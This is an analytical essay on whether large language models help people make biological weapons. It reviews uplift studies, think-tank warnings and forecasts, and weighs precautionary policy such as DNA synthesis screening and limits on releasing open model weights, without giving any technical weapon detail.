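The sharpest change came in December 2025, when Brent and McKelvey wrote that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They had questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about laboratory work with a virus and judged the guidance accurate. This shows that the models could give good instructions to someone who knew what to ask, but not that a novice could get the same instructions or follow them. Two months later, Hong and colleagues reported that novices with newer models were no more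 likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

Brent and McKelvey also challenged the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. His success is a good counterexample to the idea that difficult technical work always requires a mentor. But it involved chemistry, and Lentzos and colleagues had based their argument on the unpredictability of living organisms. One success also doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed.

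RAND doesn't have a single position on these questions. It published Brent and McKelvey's paper in a series it describes as perspectives on policy issues. The August 2026 study by Ellison and colleagues, which found that recent models had gained mostly on hard benchmark tasks, appeared as a research report, a category that RAND says is rigorously peer-reviewed. Attributing a claim only to RAND doesn't show which kind of publication it came from.

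RAND's other 2026 publications made more modest claims. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, meaning models that can operate software and work through a task in several steps. The agents could select biological tools and begin to use them, which the researchers said could reduce the expertise attackers need. They recommended testing whether agents can also design things with the tools, so they did not treat operating a tool as evidence that an agent can design with it.

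Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, who responded to an imaginary pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but they are not evidence that AI can produce such a virus, because the scenario assumes it can.

In August 2026, RAND published a report proposing nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The article does not specify which thresholds, if any, models have crossed. Guerra was especially concerned about openly available biological tools and data, which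 RAND's 2024 exercise had not tested. She acknowledged that open data helps discovery, but proposed giving legitimate scientists easier access than others to the most sensitive datasets.

Guerra's assessment is compatible with Brent and McKelvey's findings about the models' instructions but sounds much less alarming. It also fits better with the laboratory trial, which was published after Brent and McKelvey wrote.

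### How others treated the null results

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, answered the null results most directly. Its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025) warned that popular LLMs "could soon drastically lower the informational barriers" to planning and carrying out biological attacks. It quoted the review by Peppin and colleagues, which had found no immediate risk, and noted that the review relied partly on OpenAI's January 2024 study and a June 2024 assessment by Anthropic. Both companies had since become more worried.

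That is a good reason not to use the review as a guide to newer models. But CSIS went too far when it wrote that both companies now flagged "substantial and immediate biorisks", because the OpenAI statement it cited was a forecast that the company's models would pose high risks "in the near future".

The rest of the CSIS report's evidence about chatbots came mainly from AI companies' safety documents and SecureBio's virology test. The report mentioned a company trial in which an Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on a weapons-planning task. Anthropic had set 80% as the level at which a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. CSIS reported that the average score was below 80%, but readers are likely to remember the 91%. The highest score in a group tends to rise with the number of people tested, even if the model makes no difference, so it is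 weak evidence that the model helped without results from a similar group that had only the internet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said the earlier uplift studies had found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance. It gave these results little weight because the samples were small, the participants may not have resembled real attackers, and the models were out of date. It gave more weight to Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which found that the model gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. The report called this trial a "real-world uplift study", although its participants drafted plans and did no laboratory work.

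The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also noted that a study funded partly by an AI industry group had not yet reported results. This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues published the same month, which gave a less worrying answer. The report therefore went out of date almost immediately on the most relevant point, although its conclusion that larger studies were needed still stands. According to the report, such studies are scarce partly because a realistic test of AI's help with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

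The null results had little bearing on the National Academies report of March 2025, because its committee excluded general-purpose chatbots. The committee used no classified information and wrote that it did not intend its report as a threat assessment. As CSIS summarised it, the committee found that biological design tools could design simpler structures such as molecules but not self-replicating pathogens. It thought the available data on viruses were probably insufficient to train a tool that could design one.

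The committee's finding about what design tools could not do was soon out of date. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described a biological model that had generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. That virus infects bacteria, not people, and designing one that causes disease in humans may be much harder, so the result does not show that the committee misjudged the tools of early 2025. Still, claims about the limits of design tools should state the date they apply to.

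### Urgency and design tools

NTI has kept the language of its 2023 warning. In 2025 it helped RAND hold a workshop in Paris for about 25 experts. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* acknowledged that scientists and policymakers did not fully understand how capable the leading models were, or the greatest biological harm they might enable. That July, an international group of experts issued NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, developed with an NTI-linked forum. The announcement, NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*, says that AIxBio advances "increase the risk" of a deliberate or accidental release, including of agents that could cause a "global biological catastrophe", and calls for urgent action.

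Saying that AI increases the risk is a stronger claim than saying it could. However, the statement is about AI that enables people to engineer living systems, which is closer to design tools than to the chatbots that RAND and OpenAI tested in 2024, so the null results from those tests neither support nor refute it. NTI has also become more specific about what it wants. In 2023 it proposed an international forum on AI safeguards. More recently, according to Transformer, it advised developers of design tools to give only verified users access to the higher-risk ones.

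Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Fordham distinguished what AI could do now from what it might do later more clearly than Inglesby had in his 2023 testimony. In an August 2024 paper quoted by CSIS, they wrote that biological models might not be able to contribute substantially to new or enhanced pandemic pathogens "today". But they thought the ingredients for much more worrying models might already exist or soon would, and they wanted governance in place before such models arrived. They based this on AI's rapid progress and growing investment in it, not on any test of uplift.

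The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has also concentrated on design tools. With RAND, it found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether its developers had made it open source, Transformer reports, so developers did not appear to be holding back the more dangerous tools. A study cited in the International AI Safety Report rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools was therefore both. The ratings reflect what someone might do with the tools, not actual misuse.

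The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made the boldest recent claims about AI's current effect on biological threats in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026). The paper says that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape" and that LLMs can now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. The tests of written work support much of the claim about guidance, but "fundamentally transforms" is harder to defend because no published laboratory trial has found that LLMs make people much more likely to finish the work.

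### What the critics have said since

ITIF wrote in April 2024 that expert opinion had "solidified" around the view that LLMs do not significantly enhance anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. But specialists had not settled on this view. In 2025, biosecurity experts, virologists and professional-level forecasters expected LLMs to more than double novices' success rate in the laboratory trial, though their forecast was wrong. CSIS was also warning that barriers could soon fall, and OpenAI and Anthropic were adding safeguards.

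ITIF's position is still defensible as a judgement about the chatbots of January 2024, since nobody has shown that those models gave attackers significant help. ITIF does not appear to have published a reply to the later tests.

Peppin and colleagues do not appear to have answered them as a group either, but three of them, Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, are listed among the writers of the International AI Safety Report. Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote NTI's 2023 report, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are also listed. The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a text shared by people from both sides, though the listed writers did not necessarily work on the biology section or agree with every sentence.

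The writers kept the critics' uncertainty about what model capabilities mean for real attacks, but added that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone. In December 2024, the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed did not support that conclusion.

In September 2024, before SecureBio's virology test and either laboratory trial, Lentzos and colleagues claimed that a lack of practical skill is a greater barrier than a lack of information. The larger trial has since given that claim only mixed support.

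The critics had more success with their demands about method. The trials by Anthropic, by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues all included control groups with only internet access, as 1a3orn's principle of substitution requires. Defenders of the warnings now cite studies that meet this standard, unlike their own side's 2023 exercises.

### Scoring the forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told senators in July 2023 that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. CSIS reports that he thought this might be possible in as few as two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026.

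Part of this forecast came true. By the time that period began, Anthropic had measured large improvements in the plans people wrote with Claude. But Hong and colleagues, who ran their trial at the start of the period, did not find that LLMs helped more novices complete the core tasks, and nobody has published a similar trial using models from the end of it. So far, the evidence neither supports nor refutes the forecast about attackers.

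Amodei seems to have considered the matter unresolved. In an essay from early 2026, quoted by Transformer, he worried about what malicious but otherwise average people would do "if they have access to an easy way to kill millions". The "if" suggests he did not think they already had it.

The word "could" also makes the original forecast hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 80% would score 0.8² = 0.64 and a forecast of 20% would score 0.2² = 0.04. "Could" is compatible with both forecasts, so a forecaster who uses it can never be clearly wrong or get full credit for being right.

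The table applies the same approach to other dated statements. Most concern the future, but ITIF's concerned the state of expert opinion.

| Date | Statement | Verdict by November 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei: AI could greatly widen the range of capable attackers, perhaps within two to three years | Met for written help, not shown for attacks | No laboratory trial with 2026 models |
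| October 2023 | Gopal and colleagues: future models will do more harm than good if released openly | Not checkable | No date and no agreed measure of net harm |
| April 2024 | ITIF: expert opinion has solidified | Unmet | Experts disagreed openly in 2025 and 2026 |
| December 2024 | Peppin and colleagues: progress in design tools will be slow and hard to predict | Mixed | Growth in computing power slowed, but a model designed a virus that infects bacteria |
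| April 2025 | OpenAI: its models will soon cross its high-risk threshold for biology | Met formally | OpenAI applied the rating in July 2025 as a precaution |
| 2025 | Expert interviewed by CSIS: design tools will improve substantially in three to five years | Not yet due | The period runs from 2028 to 2030 |

Saying that OpenAI's forecast was "met" can mislead, because the company made the prediction, defined the threshold and decided three months later to treat a model as having reached it. The decision shows that OpenAI had become more worried, but it does not independently confirm the danger.

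The evidence is mixed on whether Peppin and colleagues were right to expect slow progress. CSIS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train the leading biological models grew about 21-fold a year between 2017 and 2021, and two- or threefold a year after that. The slowdown partly supports their expectation, but computing power is only a proxy for progress, and the design of a whole viral genome was a substantial advance.

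### Being right about the trend

A correct forecast does not show that the forecaster had good evidence. People who predicted in 2023 that chatbots would answer biology questions more accurately were right, and they had reason to expect it. The prediction that better answers would let more people make weapons had almost no evidence behind it when it was made, even if a laboratory trial in 2027 finds a large effect and the prediction turns out to be correct. Sandbrink did better than most because he told readers how uncertain his expectations were.

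The critics were right about the evidence of 2023, but those who then called the matter settled were also making a forecast. It had even less support than the forecast they were criticising, because language models were already visibly improving in April 2024.

### Trained people before novices

Some specialists never belonged to either side. They think AI could make biological attacks more likely, but, like most of Transformer's interviewees, they worry more about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about beginners with a chatbot.

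The tests give this view some support. According to Transformer, red-team studies by Google and Anthropic found that models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. An expert can recognise bad advice and ignore it. But the published laboratory trials tested only novices, so the specialists' main concern has been tested least.

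Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If most skilled people lack the motive, giving them a better AI assistant may change little.

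A calculation with invented numbers shows how novices could become a greater danger than trained people. Suppose there are 100,000 trained people and 10 million novices, and one person in a million in each group wants to start an epidemic. The expected number of attackers is then 0.1 among trained people and 10 among novices. If AI gives trained attackers a 5% chance of success and novices a 0.01% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.005 among trained people and 0.001 among novices, so trained people are the greater danger. If better models raise the novices' chance to 1%, their expected successes rise to 0.1, 20 times the figure for trained people. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about trained people while novices almost always fail, but this could become a mistake if models start to remove the reasons novices fail.

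Experts also disagree about which AI tools matter most. At a roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a Washington policy organisation, some participants emphasised the wider access that LLMs give, while others emphasised the greater harm that specialist tools may allow. The organisation concluded that facing both risks at once makes it harder for governments to take a uniform approach, as they historically have with weapons of mass destruction.

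Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between asking a model a question and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces of the answer oneself. The score of OpenAI's o3 on SecureBio's virology test initially shocked him and his team, but he also said, "I don't think we're super doomed yet". He favours several imperfect layers of defence, while Batalis thinks filling basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most.

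## Can precaution justify a warning before the proof?

The specialists who warn about AI and biology have no study proving that an attacker, whether a novice or a trained person, would succeed with AI's help. Defenders of the warnings reply that nobody should wait for proof, because it might come too late to be useful. They are applying the precautionary principle from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Under this principle, people who propose a measure don't need full certainty about the danger, but they still have to show that the measure is worth its cost.

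Applied to AI and biological weapons, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An epidemic that someone caused with AI's help could do enormous harm.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
3. Safeguards and laws take years to put in place.
4. Governments and developers must therefore act before anyone has shown uplift.

### Do the premises hold?

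Few people would dispute that epidemics can kill millions. Righetti cites an estimate of 15 million deaths from COVID-19, and his central assumption for a deliberate epidemic is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. But he also cites a review that found nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, so the estimate of the possible harm comes from natural disease rather than past attacks. It is still reasonable to assume that an attack could kill millions, but that doesn't show how likely one is. The possible death toll can also be an argument against restrictions, because AI might speed up work on a vaccine in the next natural pandemic, and slowing AI down could then lead to many deaths too.

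Developers can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, but this matters only for open models. A company that sells access to a chatbot can add filters or withdraw the model when it discovers a problem, so the premise doesn't justify special haste over closed models. For open models, it is a better argument for delaying a release until testers have finished than for a permanent ban. Even a delay prevents very little if people can already download an equally capable model. Developers can also make an open model less dangerous by filtering its training data before release, one of several protections Righetti lists.

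The third premise is correct for laws. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for checks on DNA orders, and those checks are due to take full effect in the United States in October 2027. AI companies can move much faster because they decide for themselves when to add safeguards.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A meteorite could also do irreversible harm, and defences against one would take years to build, but how much to spend on them depends on the chance of an impact, whether the defences would work, and what else the money could pay for. Biosecurity specialists are divided on the chance of harm from AI. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, collects the views of more than a dozen of them and reports no consensus about AI's likely effect on their field.

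### Putting the argument in numbers

A precautionary measure is worthwhile if p × H × s > C, where p is the yearly chance of the harm, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of the risk that the measure prevents, and C is the measure's yearly cost.

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, and a restriction on AI models would remove 30% of this extra risk at a cost of $1 billion a year. The benefit is 0.005 × $1,000 billion × 0.3 = $1.5 billion a year, which exceeds the cost. If AI adds only 0.2 points, the benefit falls to $0.6 billion and the restriction costs more than it saves. The break-even point is about 0.33 points. No existing study is precise enough to distinguish 0.2 points from 0.5, so two people who agree about everything else could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the restriction.

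The other inputs can also change the answer. If attackers switch to models that the restriction doesn't cover and the share prevented falls to 10%, the benefit drops to $0.5 billion even with the larger risk. But anyone who puts the possible damage at $100 trillion can justify the same restriction with an added yearly risk of about one in 30,000. Nobody could confirm or rule out so small a risk, so a large enough damage estimate can justify a proposal regardless of the evidence.

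A defender can fairly object that expected values understate the case for precaution. People pay more to insure their houses than they lose on average because they want to avoid ruin, and a government might likewise pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. This would lower the break-even point, but it would still matter whether the risk was 0.2 points or 0.02.

The inequality also compares acting with never acting, whereas the practical choice is often between acting now and acting after a trial. Suppose the restriction would take four years to legislate, the first year of preparation costs $50 million, and trial results will be available at the end of that year. Suppose also that AI is equally likely to add the 0.5 points or nothing, and that the danger will have arrived by the time the law could be in force. Waiting for the results before starting preparation would save at most $50 million. If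 the danger is real, it would also lose a year of protection with a net value of $500 million, which at even odds is an expected loss of $250 million. Precaution can therefore justify preparing the restriction before the proof, even though bringing it into force would not yet be justified, because its expected benefit of $0.75 billion a year would be less than its cost.

### What forecasters say

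Published estimates of the risk all depend heavily on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 hypothetical advances in LLMs. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

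Most participants expected AI to match the top team after 2030, but the researchers and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was already five times as high as they had thought.

Later forecasts don't support this. Parry and colleagues, at the same institute, put almost the same question to a different panel after o3's result was known, and the median was again 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered a second time, after learning that LLMs had not helped novices finish the laboratory trial's core tasks, the median fell to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but it suggests that the test score worried forecasters much less once a model had achieved it than when it was hypothetical. This is a reason not to base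 policy on the 1.5% figure. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher.

The figure for safeguards comes from a separate question in the 2025 survey. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus, the median expert estimated a yearly risk of 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of protections. Quoting a fall from 1.5% to 0.4% therefore combines two different scenarios. Under the package described in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the survey, governments require the leading models to stay closed, developers protect them against attempts to get round their refusals, and major economies make DNA suppliers check customers and orders.

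The experts expected the package to remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. A cut of 0.85 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people would save at least 850 lives a year on average. But the 0.4% estimate is for the whole package, so it doesn't show what checks on DNA orders would achieve if models stayed open. It is also an opinion about measures that nobody has tried together, and the experts included researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

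### Inside Righetti's model

Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI and used to work at Open Philanthropy, shows his inputs, so a reader can see where he relies on judgement. He estimates the risk separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else.

His central values for today, before AI changes anything, are as follows (the last column, the product of the others, is own calculation).

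| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would not be stopped | Would try each year | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.0060 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 per million | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 per million | 0.0005 |

The attempts add up to 0.0081 a year. Righetti assumes that one in five would grow into an epidemic, which gives a yearly chance of 0.16%. His full simulation gave a similar figure, 0.15%. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of that chance, although they are by far the smallest group. This fits the view of the specialists who worry more about trained people than about beginners.

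In Righetti's AI scenario, the share able to make a virus rises from 20% to 40% among these biologists, from 1% to 11% among graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among others. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1%, and graduates now account for most of it. However, he also doubled the share of graduates and others who would try, reasoning that an attack would look more achievable. Without the doubling, his central values give about 0.7% instead of 1.1% (own calculation). The doubling is plausible, but no study supports it, and he acknowledges that the evidence on how many people would want to attack is among the weakest in the model.

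In an appendix, he calls his overall estimate for each of the six inputs a "subjective judgement", though surveys and historical data inform several of them. His central estimate for the AI scenario is 14,000 expected deaths a year, up from 2,000, but the 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 11 outside reviewers arrived at 8,000. They had read his draft and its numbers before giving their own, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

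Righetti's scenario also depends on two results that no published trial has produced. In one, a laboratory trial, AI raises the share of graduates who can complete the whole procedure by 10 percentage points. In the other, their attack plans average 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, on which the internet-only teams of 2023 averaged about 3.5. His figure of 14,000 deaths is therefore an estimate of what would follow if AI became that useful and nobody added safeguards, not of the present danger. It could also be too low for AI as a whole, because he left out governments and larger groups.

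### What an early warning costs

Even sincere warnings can do harm, and an institution may lose credibility even if its warning is right. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%. An institution that had estimated the danger perfectly would probably look alarmist a decade later. Exaggeration makes this worse, because critics can point to the gap between the warning and the next study, as ITIF did in 2024 when it described an "about-face". People may then be less willing to listen when the institution issues a better-supported warning.

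Researchers bear some of the burden if governments act on a warning. Limits on open models would take away tools that scientists can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Even a modest measure such as checking DNA orders has drawbacks. Jason Gammack, who works for a company that makes synthetic DNA, supports mandatory checks but acknowledges in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that they are costly to run, delay some orders and sometimes force a company to refuse business. Rules that change quickly add to the expense. A stricter federal standard for these checks was due to apply from 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

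Attention and money are limited too. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that checks on synthetic DNA are necessary but only one tool among many, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of the article. She wants more resources for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. Righetti ranks the present risk from lone attackers well below other public health priorities, and he thinks that even his AI scenario calls for action but not overreaction. Alarm about chatbots could leave people less safe if it draws money away from general preparedness, or safer if it brings in money that governments would not otherwise have spent on biosecurity. The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab could be an example of either.

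Warnings might also lead someone who wants to cause mass harm to consider disease for the first time, especially if a headline describes it as easy. In Righetti's model, risk is proportional to the number of people who try, so if publicity doubled that number, the risk would double even if chatbots were useless. This effect is unproven and would be hard to detect because so few people attempt biological attacks, but it is a reason to word warnings carefully. An institution can urge governments to act without telling the public that a biological attack has become easy.

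### A measure that does not need the uplift claim

Some measures are worthwhile whether or not AI helps attackers. The best example is screening by companies that make DNA to order. As Gammack describes it, a company looks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This can stop an attacker whether they learned from a textbook or a chatbot.

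Screening works against the whole risk of a deliberate epidemic, while limits on open models work only against the part that AI adds. The table shows this difference using Righetti's central estimates of deaths and the $8.75 million per life that he takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. It also assumes that each measure prevents 10% of the deaths it could affect, an invented figure.

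| Measure | Yearly benefit if AI adds nothing | Yearly benefit in Righetti's AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | $1.75 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Limits on open models | None | $10.5 billion |

On these assumptions, screening that costs less than $1.75 billion a year would be worthwhile even if every warning about chatbots were wrong. Someone who gave the AI scenario a one in ten chance would value screening at about $2.8 billion a year and limits on open models at about $1.05 billion. Nobody knows the true shares prevented, so the table can't show that screening is cheap enough or that limits on open models are too expensive. It does show that only screening would still have value if the uplift claim is false.

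This may explain why NTI and ITIF, which disagree about chatbots, could both favour rules of this kind. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also called for reform of biosecurity oversight. According to Evans, Lim and Jeffery's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the commission's recommendation partly inspired the 2026 Senate bill on screening.

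### The slow progress of DNA screening

Although it has support from many sides, screening has moved slowly in the United States.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI called for a national framework for screening |
| 2024 | The White House science office issued the framework, which applied to people who take federal research money |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked Biden's order |
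| May 2025 | Trump's order on the safety of biological research told the office to strengthen the framework |
| August 2025 | The office missed the deadline for doing so |
| January 2026 | Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issued a new policy with penalties |
| October 2027 | The policy is due to take full effect |

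The screening framework remained in place after the order that created it ended. Trump rejected Biden's approach to AI but kept the framework under an order on biological research. That order also directed the science office to plan for screening outside federally funded work, and the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed screening, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The framework would have been less likely to survive if it had depended on one president's view of chatbots.

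According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the new policy, researchers with federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and check orders with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

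The policy came 15 months after the deadline, and its legal basis is fairly weak. It binds only people and organisations that take federal money, and a later administration can revise it. NIST's duties depend on available funding. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford doubts the funding will arrive in time, but calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who helped conceive both MIT studies of 2023, also welcomed the policy, though he expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

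Only Congress can extend the duty to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026, and the House has a similar one, but neither had become law by mid-November. NTI now aims to get the legislation enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

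The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill because it would set practical standards that many leading American companies already follow. This is a good argument and needs no claim about AI, but it also shows who might benefit. Companies that already pay for screening would like their competitors to pay for it too, and Gammack says that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. Melissa Hopkins of the same centre, in her policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the challenges for screening policy. She also thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, which would spread the practice without a treaty.

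The history supports the premise that laws take years, since full enforcement of screening will come four years after Biden's order. But the delay had little to do with missing proof of uplift. Screening was late even though it had supporters in both parties and in the industry, so exaggerated claims about chatbots would probably not have sped it up.

### Limits on open models

The case for restricting the publication of model weights depends much more on the uplift claim. If LLMs add little to what an attacker can do, restrictions bring almost no benefit to offset the loss to researchers. If LLMs add a great deal, delaying restrictions by even a few months could be dangerous, because a published model stays available permanently. The trials so far have not ruled out either possibility.

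One way to respect both possibilities is to agree in advance on what would trigger a restriction. A government could pass a law that limits the release of weights only for models that reach a stated result, such as Righetti's increase of 10 percentage points in a laboratory trial. Developers' capability thresholds work the same way, though the developers set them and judge whether a model has reached them. The weakness of such a trigger is delay, because better models may be on sale by the time a trial is published. A government could compensate by setting the trigger below the level it fears, or by testing models before release. Either choice would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but for a limited time and a stated reason.

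The trigger itself would depend on judgement. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that even a fivefold gain in the laboratory would little more than double the risk of a large outbreak, and someone has to decide whether that is enough. Still, a public argument about a stated threshold is easier to resolve than one about whether chatbots "could" help terrorists.

### Recommending action without overstating proof

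A warning can be both urgent and accurate if it separates findings from forecasts and recommendations. In October 2023, an institution could have written that chatbots answered many biology questions but that no published study had compared them with a search engine. It could have added that it expected models to match specialists on written questions within a few years but was much less sure this would help novices in a laboratory, and given a probability for each. It could then have asked governments to require DNA screening at once, because screening would be useful even if the forecast was wrong, and to fund controlled trials before deciding about open models.

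Such a text would have included most of the institutions' requests. It would also have made the institutions easier to hold to account, because a forecast with a probability and a date can turn out to be wrong. An institution that had said which result would change its mind could have used the null results of 2024 to reassess its forecast, and nobody could have called that a reversal.

The warning should also keep its caveats in a press release, where NTI and others lost theirs. A writer can put the main limitation in the same sentence as the main claim, so that an editor who quotes one has to quote the other. "Chatbots may soon help people make biological weapons, but no study has yet shown that they do" is short enough for a headline.

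NTI's November 2026 article on DNA screening comes close to this standard. It argues for a law mainly on the grounds that the new policy leaves out everyone without federal funding, which anyone can check by reading the policy. A reader who thinks chatbots are useless to terrorists could still accept the whole argument.
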